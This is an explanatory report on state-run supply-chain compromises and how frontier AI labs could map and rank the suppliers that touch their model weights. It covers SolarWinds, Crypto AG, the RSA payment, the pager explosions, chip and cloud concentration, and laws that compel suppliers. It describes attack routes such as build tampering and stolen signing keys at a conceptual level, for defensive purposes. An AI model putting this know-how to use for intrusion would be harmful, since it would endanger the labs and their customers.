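# Supply-chain compromises by states and what they mean for AI labs

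## What a supply-chain compromise is and why states use one

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its target through a product, component or service the target already trusts. For example, an office firewall might block most unsolicited internet traffic but let in updates for the accounting program, because an administrator has listed its maker as a trusted sender. The computer behind the firewall verifies the maker's digital signature and installs the update. If an intruder at the maker altered the update before the maker signed it, the altered version gets in the same way, without any mistake by the office.

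A supply-chain compromise is the manipulation of a product, or of its delivery, before the final customer receives it. Defenders commonly use this definition, which comes from *Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), a primer from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, adds that the method always takes at least two attacks, one on a supplier and another that uses the supplier to attack someone else.

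MITRE's definition covers only tampering that happens before the customer receives the product. A cloud service or login system stays connected to its customers long afterwards, and an intruder at the company that runs it can enter their networks at any time. MITRE classifies such cases separately, as "trusted relationship", but defenders face much the same problem with both types, and the broader definition includes both. It excludes honest mistakes. The Log4j flaw of 2021, for example, was accidental, though it let attackers into many organisations through code that those organisations all trusted.

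### The basic terms

A hardened perimeter is the defended boundary of a network, made up of the firewalls, mail filters and login checks that block or inspect incoming traffic. A supplier is anyone whose hardware, software or service an organisation relies on, including unpaid volunteers who maintain open-source code. Much open-source code reaches programmers through a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript that lets them install a stranger's work with a single command.

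A software company's programmers write source code, and a build system, which is a set of machines and scripts, turns it into the program that customers install. The company then applies code signing, using a private key to attach a cryptographic signature that any customer's computer can check. A valid signature shows that someone who had the key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the code before that. ODNI lists two ways to get around code signing: stealing the key and inserting malicious code before the company signs.

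Firmware is software stored in a device. It runs beneath the operating system, where most security tools can't reach it. An implant is anything an attacker leaves inside a product or network to keep access. Often the first implant does little more than report where it is installed, and the attackers then send further malware, called a second stage, only to the victims they have selected.

### Where a product can be altered

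*T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reproduces MITRE's list of points where a product can be tampered with, from the programmer's tools to the sale of counterfeit goods. Arranged along the life of a product, these points come to seven.

1. Design. The weakness is in the specification, so every copy has it. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to the classified information of dozens of countries, as RAND (2024) recounts in a study of how attackers might steal AI models. RAND also lists Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in which the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, allegedly placed a backdoor.

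2. Source code. Somebody changes what the programmers wrote. Juniper Networks disclosed in 2015 that its firewalls contained unauthorised code, without naming a culprit. In 2024 a backdoor came to light in xz Utils, a small open-source compression tool present on most Linux systems; many people suspect a state, but that is suspicion only.

3. Build. The source code stays clean and the malicious part goes in while the machines assemble the product, so a reviewer who reads every line of source finds nothing. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, the introduction to an industry standard, draws the same line between source integrity and build integrity. SolarWinds is the best-known case: the American and British governments attributed it in April 2021 to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). The telephone-software company 3CX is another.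 MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) assigns it to a group called AppleJeus, which security firms link to North Korea.

4. Signing. The attacker steals or forges the supplier's signature. The makers of Flame, an espionage toolkit that spread mainly in Iran, forged Microsoft certificates and passed their malware off as a Microsoft update. The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, from a Washington think tank, judges that a state probably built it, but names none.

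5. Delivery. The product changes somewhere between the supplier and the customer. Interdiction is the physical version: documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment, adding implants and sending the parcels on. In software, an attacker can swap the file on the supplier's website. American prosecutors have charged Russian government employees over a campaign of this kind, which hid the Havex malware in software for the energy industry.

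6. Update. The product arrives clean and turns hostile later. NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, began as a hijacked update to a Ukrainian tax program, and the Atlantic Council attributes it to the Russian group Sandworm.

7. Connected services. The attacker takes over something the customer's systems consult every day. In the Storm-0558 case the intruders, whom Microsoft places in China, obtained a Microsoft key and forged login tokens for the email of dozens of organisations. Criminals use this route as well: in 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ got into Okta, an identity provider (a service that logs users in to many other systems), through one of Okta's own contractors.

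States account for a minority of the known cases. *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) counted 117 attacks on software supply chains over a decade and traced at least 32 of them to states, most notably Russia and China. A quarter of the 117 went through software updates. By 2023 the same project had recorded 168 attacks (Atlantic Council, *Software Supply Chain Security*, 2023). The data come from public reports, and the Atlantic Council calls them a lower bound, skewed towards the few countries that security researchers usually watch. They also cover only software, so they are of little use for estimating how often a state tampers with a shipment or buys a supplier outright.

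### What a state gains and what it pays

The main advantage of a supply-chain compromise is that it lets a state enter a target's systems through a supplier the target already trusts. ODNI argues that this route has become more attractive because defences have improved in most other places, while many of the channels companies use to write and distribute software still lack adequate protection. It offers no figures, but the reasoning is sound enough, because as a perimeter improves, the products already allowed through it become relatively more valuable to an attacker. Some of these products also have broad access once inside. SolarWinds' Orion, for example, was a network-monitoring program, so it needed a view of nearly everything on the networks it monitored.

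A supply-chain compromise can also reach many targets at once. About 18,000 customers were exposed to the altered Orion update, though the SVR followed up on far fewer. Microsoft, Cisco, the US Treasury and the Pentagon were among the victims. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, says "they got a lot with one hack." This reach is useful even to a state with few targets. In the 2018 ShadowHammer operation, which the Atlantic Council tentatively links to a Chinese group, the attackers sent a malicious ASUS update to nearly a million machines to find about 600 of them.

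Trusted software also tends to stay installed, which suits spies who want long-term access. MITRE dates the first activity in the SolarWinds campaign to August 2019 and its discovery to December 2020, about sixteen months later. The Crypto AG operation lasted for decades. Long stays are normal in espionage however the spies get in. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that espionage intrusions in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds.

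Deniability is a weaker benefit than it appears. A design flaw can pass for an engineer's error, and the NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG is still officially an allegation. ODNI acknowledges that it can be hard to attribute an operation to a specific intelligence service. But it also notes that the complexity of these operations often points to a state, which narrows the suspects. Two governments named the SVR as responsible for the SolarWinds compromise four months after its discovery, and the United States announced sanctions on Russian technology companies at the same time.

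Supply-chain compromises take extra preparation, however, because the state has to break into a supplier before it can begin on the target. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, is an extreme example. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to press reports that RAND cites, the operation needed several front companies and attacks on five vendors to get a single mechanic with a USB stick into the building.

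Not every supplier is so expensive to compromise. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked twenty specialists to rate methods of attack for five grades of attacker, the lowest being roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. The specialists considered attacks through shared software feasible at every grade, because almost anyone can upload a package to a public registry. They thought hardware tampering was much harder for the two lowest grades, which lack the factory contacts or physical access it requires. These ratings are opinions, but they fit the record of past attacks, since criminals constantly use package registries and hardly ever chip factories.

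The second drawback is collateral damage. The NotPetya malware was aimed at Ukraine but spread beyond it, stopping work at Maersk, FedEx and the drug company Merck, among others. The Atlantic Council puts the total cost above $10 billion. An espionage implant does less harm, but it still leaves a security hole in the networks of thousands of bystanders and gives their governments a grievance.

Finally, any customer who receives the implant can find it, and one discovery is enough to expose the whole operation. The 3CX operation ended in March 2023, about four months after it began, when security companies published what they had seen and other customers could search for the same files. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, exposed the SolarWinds operation in the same way. Attackers therefore have good reason to send the second stage to as few machines as they can, and a supplier with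 many alert customers is in one respect a worse place to hide than a supplier with few.

### The cheaper ways in

Most intrusions don't begin with a supplier. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) breaks down the 2025 intrusions for which its investigators could establish how the attacker got in. Exploits, which directly attack a flaw in the victim's own systems, accounted for 32%. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into handing over access, accounted for 11%, email phishing for 6% and insiders for 6%. Another 5% came through another organisation's accounts or infrastructure. Mandiant includes software supply-chain compromise in a mixed category of other methods, which accounted for 13%.

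These figures cover criminals and states together, and they probably understate the quieter methods, since unnoticed intrusions aren't counted. The mix also varies by type of system. In the cloud, voice phishing led with 23%, followed by third-party compromise at 17%, while exploits accounted for only 6%, according to SecurityWeek's report on the same research. Still, the general order is plausible, because a state that can get in by telephoning the help desk has little reason to spend a year compromising a supplier. States also use insiders. Most of the insiders Mandiant found in 2025 were North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs.

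A capable intelligence service combines methods. The SVR guessed passwords and sent phishing emails in the same campaign that altered Orion, and the Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust Report Summary* (2021) describes the altered update as only one of several ways in. RAND, which lists 38 routes to an AI developer's most valuable files, warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not protect against the others. A laboratory that audits every supplier but neglects its help desk has therefore spent its money badly. Supply-chain compromise matters most to organisations that have already blocked the easier routes.

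### Why AI labs have a particular problem

A frontier developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces a set of learned numbers called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $78 million and that having it process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. These figures are old, but they show how much more expensive it is to train a model than to use it. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, part of which he may be able to work out from the weights file.

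A lab can't lock its model weights in a vault, as a company could with most secrets of this value, because weights are useful only when loaded on machines that answer customers around the clock. Those machines are full of other companies' products. RAND's inventory of things an attacker might tamper with includes the AI chips, operating systems, code repositories, monitoring tools, chat and video-conference software, printers and building wiring, almost none of which the lab made. However, the weight files run to terabytes, so defenders can spot a copy being taken out more easily than a stolen document.

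An intruder who gets into a lab's office systems does not necessarily get the model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models, according to a New York Times report relayed by Carrier Management (2024). OpenAI did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government, according to Fortune (2024). News reports tend to describe both this kind of intrusion and the theft of weights as a breach of an AI lab, though the two are very different. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers and off all laptops, which RAND includes in the second of its five security levels and every level above it.

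The office network does hold know-how, which may be very valuable even to a thief who can reach nothing else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that training methods and design ideas are scattered over laptops, documents, chat channels and people's heads, so they can't be locked away. Stolen weights give a rival immediate use of one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, if it has enough chips and engineers.

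The offices also hold credentials that can lead attackers further in. In May 2026 attackers poisoned TanStack, a set of open-source components on the npm registry, by taking over the project's release system during a build, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* names the attackers as a group called TeamPCP and mentions no state. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and from there stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of harm to its production systems or intellectual property. But the repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no sign of misuse but replaced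 them anyway, because a thief could have used them to sign a fake app as OpenAI and attack its customers.

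## Mapping what a frontier AI developer depends on

A lab can respond quickly to an incident like TanStack only if it already knows which products it runs and what each can reach. The purchase ledger is a poor source for this information because it omits open-source packages, which cost nothing. It also ranks everything else by price, although some of the most powerful components in a server are among the cheapest.

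It is better to start from the weights and work outwards. The defender first lists every machine that stores the weights or loads them into memory. This includes the storage for checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model saved so that training can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. For each machine, the defender lists which products run on it, which products can send it code or commands, and which accounts can log in to it, then repeats this for those products and accounts. After three or four rounds, the list will probably include the office laptops, the login service and the firm that maintains the cooling.

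Each entry in the inventory needs the supplier's name, the version, how updates arrive and, where possible, the supplier's own suppliers. Some software companies provide an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of a product's components. The defender should then check the inventory against records kept for other reasons, such as those showing which outside addresses servers contact and which applications are connected to the login service. A lab that rents its servers will have to ask the cloud company about the servers' firmware, since it usually can't inspect it directly.

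*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, provides an outline for mapping the technical layers. It divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and lists the typical components of each. It leaves the supply chain to a separate project, so the defender has to add the suppliers.

### Chips, memory and servers

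Nvidia holds about 70% of the market for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Measured by computing power, its share is similar, at about 65%. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of over 13 million of its H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by all makers at roughly 20 million. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the main chips that cloud companies design for themselves, but these also depend on less visible suppliers. Broadcom works with Google on the TPU, while Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's chip subsidiary, according to Epoch AI.

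TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all these designs. It makes the custom chips of all five of the largest cloud companies, so a lab that moves from Nvidia to Trainium still depends on TSMC. Estimates of TSMC's share depend heavily on how the market is defined. The most relevant figure for an AI lab is Epoch AI's estimate of about 90% of advanced fabrication, the kind that AI chips need. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of all contract chipmaking, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Zeng (2026), of the market-research firm IDC, expects 44% for 2026 on a much broader definition of the industry. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel released a laptop processor and Samsung a phone chip on competing 2-nanometre processes in early 2026. But neither company is yet a second source for the chips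 a lab buys.

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. AI chips usually use a process called CoWoS, which TSMC also essentially controls, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, though SemiMedia reports that the packaging firms ASE and SPIL have picked up overflow orders. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so this layer is becoming less concentrated. Spare capacity is scarce, however. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, so anyone who wanted to replace a supplier quickly would have to wait behind them.

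Published market shares are less helpful for complete servers. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), also of IDC, give Dell 10.0% of server revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and Supermicro 9.3%. But 53.2% went to contract manufacturers that sell directly to large customers, which IDC reports as a single group. The figures also cover all kinds of servers. A defender needs to know which manufacturer built the machines the lab uses, and often only the cloud company has that information.

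Servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor, restart or reinstall a machine even when its main system is down. DIGITIMES reports that Aspeed, a Taiwanese chip designer, dominates the BMC market. The only estimate of its share at hand is a rough one from an investor's blog. *個股報告解析-Aspeed 信驊科技* (brodoginvestment) puts it at about 70% and relays a forecast of 84% for 2026. Nuvoton is an alternative supplier and is adding cloud companies to its customers, according to *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* (Liu, 2026).

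The number of BMCs per rack is also growing. Aspeed counted 12 in a rack of H100 chips and 87 in a rack of the later GB200, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and in May 2026 DIGITIMES reported 120 per rack. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who takes over the management systems, including BMCs, could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends giving the management network the highest grade of protection.

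Nvidia is also the main supplier of networking equipment. Of the four high-speed networks that Guo and Tomlinson cite as examples, Nvidia sells three (NVLink, InfiniBand and Spectrum-X) and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells the fourth. A lab can connect racks with ordinary Ethernet switches from several other makers, but it has no real alternative to NVLink inside a rack of Nvidia chips.

### Who owns the machines

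OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest, mostly from a small group of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table combines several Epoch AI estimates, using median figures for computing power in December 2025 and a list of operators that reflects deals signed since then.

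| Lab | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Main chips | Operators of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google TPU, Nvidia | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Nvidia, AMD | Meta, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius |
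| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Nvidia | SpaceX |

Google serves four of the five labs, including its own, and CoreWeave serves three. No operator serves all five. Some labs also depend on direct competitors. Anthropic, for example, rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built for itself.

A lab's models also run on outside computers that the lab does not rent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over the computers involved. Those computers hold the weights too, so these services belong near the top of the inventory of dependencies.

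### Software, logins and contractors

AI servers almost always run Linux. Several companies package it, but they all build on the same kernel (the core of the operating system), so a lab that switches packagers still depends on that kernel. The software that operates the chips, CUDA for Nvidia and ROCm for AMD, runs on top of the kernel. A lab can choose between them when it buys the chips, but afterwards only the chip's maker can supply a working driver.

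The leading training frameworks are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. Labs add libraries for very large models, such as Nvidia's Megatron Core and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and use Slurm or Kubernetes to divide work among machines. All of these are open source, so a lab could in principle take over the code if the maintainers failed, but it would still depend on the hundreds of smaller packages that the code pulls in. A lab that runs Megatron Core on CUDA, on Nvidia chips joined by NVLink, depends on Nvidia at four layers, which an inventory sorted only by layer would not show.

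Well-known companies supply the office side. Microsoft owns GitHub, where many companies keep their code, and GitHub owns the npm registry. Okta, Microsoft and Google are leading identity providers. CrowdStrike and Microsoft are among the largest sellers of endpoint security, software that monitors every laptop and server for signs of attack. This software needs deep access to those machines and updates itself constantly. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world within hours.

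Data contractors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people to write and grade training examples. They seldom run software on a lab's servers, but the instructions they work from reveal what the lab is trying to teach its models. A contractor can also become tied to a lab's competitor. In 2025, while other labs were among Scale AI's customers, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in Scale's chief executive, according to Epoch AI.

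For all these products, a lab's own counts are more useful than market shares. The relevant figures are the proportion of its administrators who log in through one provider and the proportion of its servers that run one security agent. In a well-organised company, both are often 100%.

### Ranking the suppliers

The finished inventory may have thousands of entries, far too many to examine equally. A simple way to rank them is to score each product from 1 (least worrying) to 5 (most worrying) on five questions:

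1. Privilege: how much can the product do on the systems where it runs?
2. Path: how few further steps separate it from the weights?
3. Change: how often does a new version arrive?
4. Concealment: how hard would it be for the lab to notice tampering?
5. Replacement: how long would it take to switch to something else?

The total is privilege × path × (change + concealment + replacement). Privilege and path multiply because a product that scores low on either can do little damage to the weights, whatever its other scores. The other three add together because each increases the risk by itself. The scores below are invented examples for a lab with a reasonably well-separated network.

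| Supplier of | Privilege | Path | Change | Concealment | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 300 |
| BMC firmware | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 220 |
| Login service | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 132 |
| Training data | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The driver scores 5 × 5 × (3 + 4 + 5) = 300. It runs with the highest privileges on machines that hold the weights, and the lab can't replace it without replacing the chips. The login service changes daily without anyone's approval, but an intruder there would still have to pose as an employee with access and then get the files out. Adding all five scores instead would give the driver 22 and the data contractor 11, making the contractor look half as dangerous as the driver, which is clearly wrong if the worry is theft.

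These totals depend on both who made a product and how the lab installed it. If engineers move the BMCs to an isolated network, their path score drops from 4 to 2 and their total falls to 110, below the login service's. If the login service can open the weight store on its own, its path score becomes 5 and its total rises to 220. Often the cheapest way to deal with a worrying supplier is to restrict what its product can reach.

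The totals only show what to examine first. A product with 220 points is not twice as likely to fail as one with 110. They also cover only theft. A defender concerned about sabotage should score everything again, replacing the question about the path to the weights with one about influence over what the model learns. If the data contractor scored 4 on that question, its total would be 36, which is still low but no longer negligible. Neither version considers whether a government can compel the supplier to help it, so the defender needs to judge that separately.

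### When a second supplier helps

Because these dependencies are so concentrated, a state could reach every leading lab at once with a single compromise. The Nvidia driver is probably the clearest example, because all five labs rely on fleets that contain Nvidia chips.

A large supplier may be more secure than a small one because it can pay for a full-time security team, specially protected signing keys and outside testers, none of which the volunteers behind xz Utils could have afforded. It also has more customers who might notice an implant. Size does not guarantee security, however. Microsoft is among the richest companies in the world, yet the Storm-0558 intruders still obtained one of its signing keys. The Foundation for American Innovation also observes that buyers of AI hardware have less leverage because there are so few vendors. A lab with no alternative supplier may therefore struggle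 to insist on better security.

Adding a second supplier can lower or raise a lab's risk, depending on whether an attacker has to defeat both products or only one. Suppose each product has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the other. If an attacker has to defeat both, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, a twentieth of the risk with one product. A lab gets this benefit when it requires a login from one company and a hardware key from another before anyone can open the weight store. If defeating either product is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, almost double the risk with one product. This happens when a lab installs two remote-access tools on the same servers or keeps full copies of its weights with two cloud companies.

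The twentyfold improvement also assumes that the two products share no components. Suppose 2 of the 5 percentage points of risk come from a component inside both, such as an open-source library. The chance of losing both products then rises from 0.25% to about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. Two cloud companies may well use the same Nvidia drivers and Aspeed controllers, so a defender needs to compare their components before treating them as independent.

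Anthropic uses four operators and three families of chips, which gives it some protection against a shortage or a quarrel with any one supplier. But each operator whose machines load the full weights is another place where an attacker could steal them. A lab can reduce this risk by confining its most valuable model to one or two operators and using the others for work that doesn't need it.

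## Judging who controls a supplier

The ranking does not cover whose orders a supplier might follow. An intelligence service can get a supplier's help by buying the company, paying it or legally compelling it. A defender can sometimes discover a hidden owner, but a private payment or a secret order leaves much less evidence.

### Ownership: Crypto AG and the exploding pagers

Crypto AG sold cipher machines from neutral Switzerland to more than 120 countries. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million and split it equally. Most of what is known about the operation comes from two secret histories, one that the CIA completed in 2004 and one that German officials compiled in 2008. Miller's *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (2020), published in the Washington Post, drew on both. Participants who were proud of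 the operation wrote these histories, but the central facts are about as certain as facts about espionage can be. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an investigation by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, accepted the CIA history as genuine after checking it against Swiss information, though it found mistakes about Switzerland.

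An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message by combining it with a stream of characters that should look random. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a clever designer could make the stream look endless but repeat soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto launched the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The NSA still had to intercept each message, but at times the rigged algorithms cut months of codebreaking to seconds. Crypto made secure models for friendly governments and weak ones for everyone else. According to the BND history, the weaknesses had to escape the usual statistical tests, and anyone who found one had to be able to mistake it for human error.

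Miller reports that American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages from Crypto machines during the Iran–Iraq war and could read 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. The NSA monitored the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David talks, and the United States passed intelligence from Argentine traffic to Britain during the Falklands War. At times, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought any because they were suspicious of the company's Western ties.

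The new owners hid behind an existing holding company. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* traces it to 1950, when Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, set it up in Liechtenstein to reduce his taxes. Its bearer shares belonged to whoever held the certificates, so no register had to name an owner. After the sale, only one member of Crypto's new board knew about the CIA. Even a perfect ownership check would have come too late, because Hagelin had cooperated with American intelligence since the 1950s. The CIA paid him $855,000 in 1960 to renew the arrangement, and he still owned the company when the NSA designed the H-460.

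In 2024 Israel used a seller that was a front. Pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon on 17 September, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed over 40 people and injured about 3,000, according to L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon*. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Its founder said that BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm, had designed and made them and that Gold Apollo only collected a royalty (Fortune, 2024).

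The New York Times, as relayed by Babel, cited intelligence sources who described BAC as an Israeli front and said two more companies concealed the people behind it. BAC also sold ordinary pagers to other customers, while Hezbollah's pagers had explosive in the batteries. Israel's responsibility is well established. A US official told NPR (2024) that Israel had informed Washington of its role, and Prime Minister Netanyahu acknowledged the operation that November. The corporate details are less certain, since the Hungarian outlet Telex reported, according to DW, that a Bulgarian company, Norta Global, was really behind the deal.

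Fairly simple checks might have raised suspicion. Reporters who went to BAC's address found only a sheet of paper with its name on it. Gold Apollo's founder told NPR that the pagers contained a chip his company does not use, which a buyer could have discovered by comparing a pager with a genuine model. An inventory therefore needs to record who actually makes each product as well as its brand.

### Payment: the RSA contract

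An intelligence service that wants to change only one design decision doesn't need to own the company. RSA, an American security firm, sold BSAFE, an encryption toolkit that other companies built into their products. By default, BSAFE used Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator mentioned earlier, whose output is predictable to anyone who chose its constants for that purpose. Menn (2013) reported for Reuters, in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made this generator the default. That was more than a third of the previous year's revenue at the RSA division involved.

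In a response quoted by Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew was flawed, or any contract with the intention of weakening its products. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption. When researchers raised the possibility of a backdoor in 2007, it had relied on the judgement of NIST, which had published the generator as a standard.

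This denial covers what RSA knew and intended, not whether the NSA paid for the default. Princeton CITP finds it plausible that RSA did not know about the flaw in 2004 but considers the later explanation weak, because NIST never recommended any particular generator as a default. Several current and former RSA employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company. The report of the payment rests on two anonymous sources, so the payment is best described as credibly reported but unproven. If it happened, RSA may well have taken the money without understanding what the NSA wanted.

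An ownership check on RSA would have found nothing in 2004, since it was a publicly traded American company. Its product offered better clues. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) points out that the random number generator RSA made the default was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and that its output was measurably biased. A customer can ask a supplier why it chose such a default and whether any single customer provides a large share of revenue for the unit that makes the product.

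### Legal compulsion

Governments can also order suppliers to help. The table covers only what the laws provide.

| Law | What it can require | Approval and secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| US: section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Communication service providers must give the help needed to collect the communications of foreigners abroad | A court reviews the programme yearly but not each target; providers must protect its secrecy and can challenge an order |
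| US: national security letters to communications companies | Companies must hand over subscriber and billing records, but not the content of messages | The FBI needs no judge beforehand; it can impose a gag, which the company can challenge |
| China: National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" | The law requires no court order; those who help must keep what they learn secret |
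| China: rules on network product vulnerabilities (2021) | Makers of network products must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days | The duty applies automatically; nobody may pass unpublished details abroad except to the product's maker |
| UK: technical capability notices under the Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Operators must maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption they applied | A minister issues the notice and a judicial commissioner approves it; the operator needs permission to disclose it |

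American agencies use section 702 constantly, against well over 200,000 foreign targets a year by their own count, and the Snowden documents named Microsoft, Google and Apple among the companies that supplied data. But there is no public case in which the government used section 702 to make a company alter a product, and in 2017 US officials told Senator Ron Wyden that they had not so far asked the court to force a provider to change its encryption. The FBI issues thousands of national security letters a year, but these obtain records and are of little use for tampering. When Congress renewed section 702 in 2024, it widened the definition of a provider to include many companies with access to communications equipment, which could matter to data-centre operators. That renewal ran only until April 2026, so a defender should check the text currently in force.

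China's intelligence law is much broader as written, but there is no public case of a company altering a product because of it. Huawei argues that the law does not oblige companies to install backdoors. Its critics reply that a Chinese company has no independent court where it could contest a demand from the security services. The critics have the better argument about whether a company could be forced to comply, but neither side has evidence about whether this has happened.

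There is more public evidence of how the vulnerability rules work in practice. In December 2021 China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company, which had reported the Log4j flaw to its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. The Atlantic Council later traced how reported flaws could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more unpatched flaws, though it could not prove the connection. The rules can also cover foreign companies that sell in China. A Western supplier may therefore have to tell Beijing about a weakness before its customers have a fix, even if it cooperates in no other way.

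The best-known British case involves Apple. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers two weeks later and challenged the order before a tribunal. The American intelligence chief announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new one limited to British users. A company that receives such an order may not discuss it, so outsiders learned of Apple's case through leaks and the change to its service.

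### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Governments also suspect suppliers without having seen an order or an implant. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its security chief, David Reber, added that chips should not have backdoors, because hackers and hostile states would try to exploit them.

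The dispute was over the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to prevent chip smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible ways to verify a chip's location: inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip.

A signal-based check can use timing to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because light can travel only 3,000 kilometres in that time, there and back. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a smuggled chip can't appear closer to the server than it is.

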